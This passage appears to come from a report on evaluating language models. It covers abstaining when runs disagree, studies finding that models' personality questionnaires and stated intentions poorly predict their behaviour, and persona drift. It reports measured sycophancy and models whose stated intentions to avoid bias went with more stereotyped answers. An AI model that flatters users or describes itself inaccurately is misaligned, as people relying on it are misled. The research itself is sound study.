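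Counting each model separately, the agents produced 61 consistent results on hard questions, and the original scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were actually correct, which leaves about 36 errors. A consistent answer to a hard question was therefore still wrong more often than right.

Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama answered only 54% to 62% of the questions but got 87% to 88% of those right, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by only one point under the same rule.

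### Comparing what models say with what they do

A model's questionnaire scores may not predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the personality scores of 12 models with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, honesty, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

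Models' answers to more specific questions predict their behaviour better than Big Five personality scores do, at least within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the task itself, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. The answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the tasks on risk, honesty and sycophancy, compared with only 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits.

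The average correlation of 0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation in behaviour, but the models differed widely. Across all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the bias task, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias were associated with more stereotyped answers.

The models' questionnaire answers were also in the conversation during the task, so the models may have just acted to match them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy. Separate conversations are the more realistic test, since people who survey a model before using it will rarely keep the survey in every later conversation.

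Models' self-descriptions can also stay the same while their behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing strongly marked personas rated themselves almost the same after 18 turns of conversation as after six, but observers' ratings of how strongly the persona came across fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

Geng and colleagues also measured actions, by giving models tools whose use implied a political position. The models' actions changed about as often after reading long texts as after a shorter research task (25.6% and 23.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10.1% and 9.9% for GPT-5). But GPT-5's stated positions changed much more often after reading (13.5%) than after research (1.7%). The published rates are not corrected for sampling noise, which could account for many of the changed actions.

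Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a triage model is cautious. A questionnaire would show how the model describes itself. Simulated patients would show how high the risk must be before it recommends emergency care, because the tester controls how ill each patient is. A log of its work would show what it did with real patients, including any tests it ordered first. However, a low number of emergency referrals in the log might only mean that few patients were seriously ill. To learn why a rewording changes the model's advice, the hospital could reword the simulated cases and record the model's risk estimate and its decision each time.
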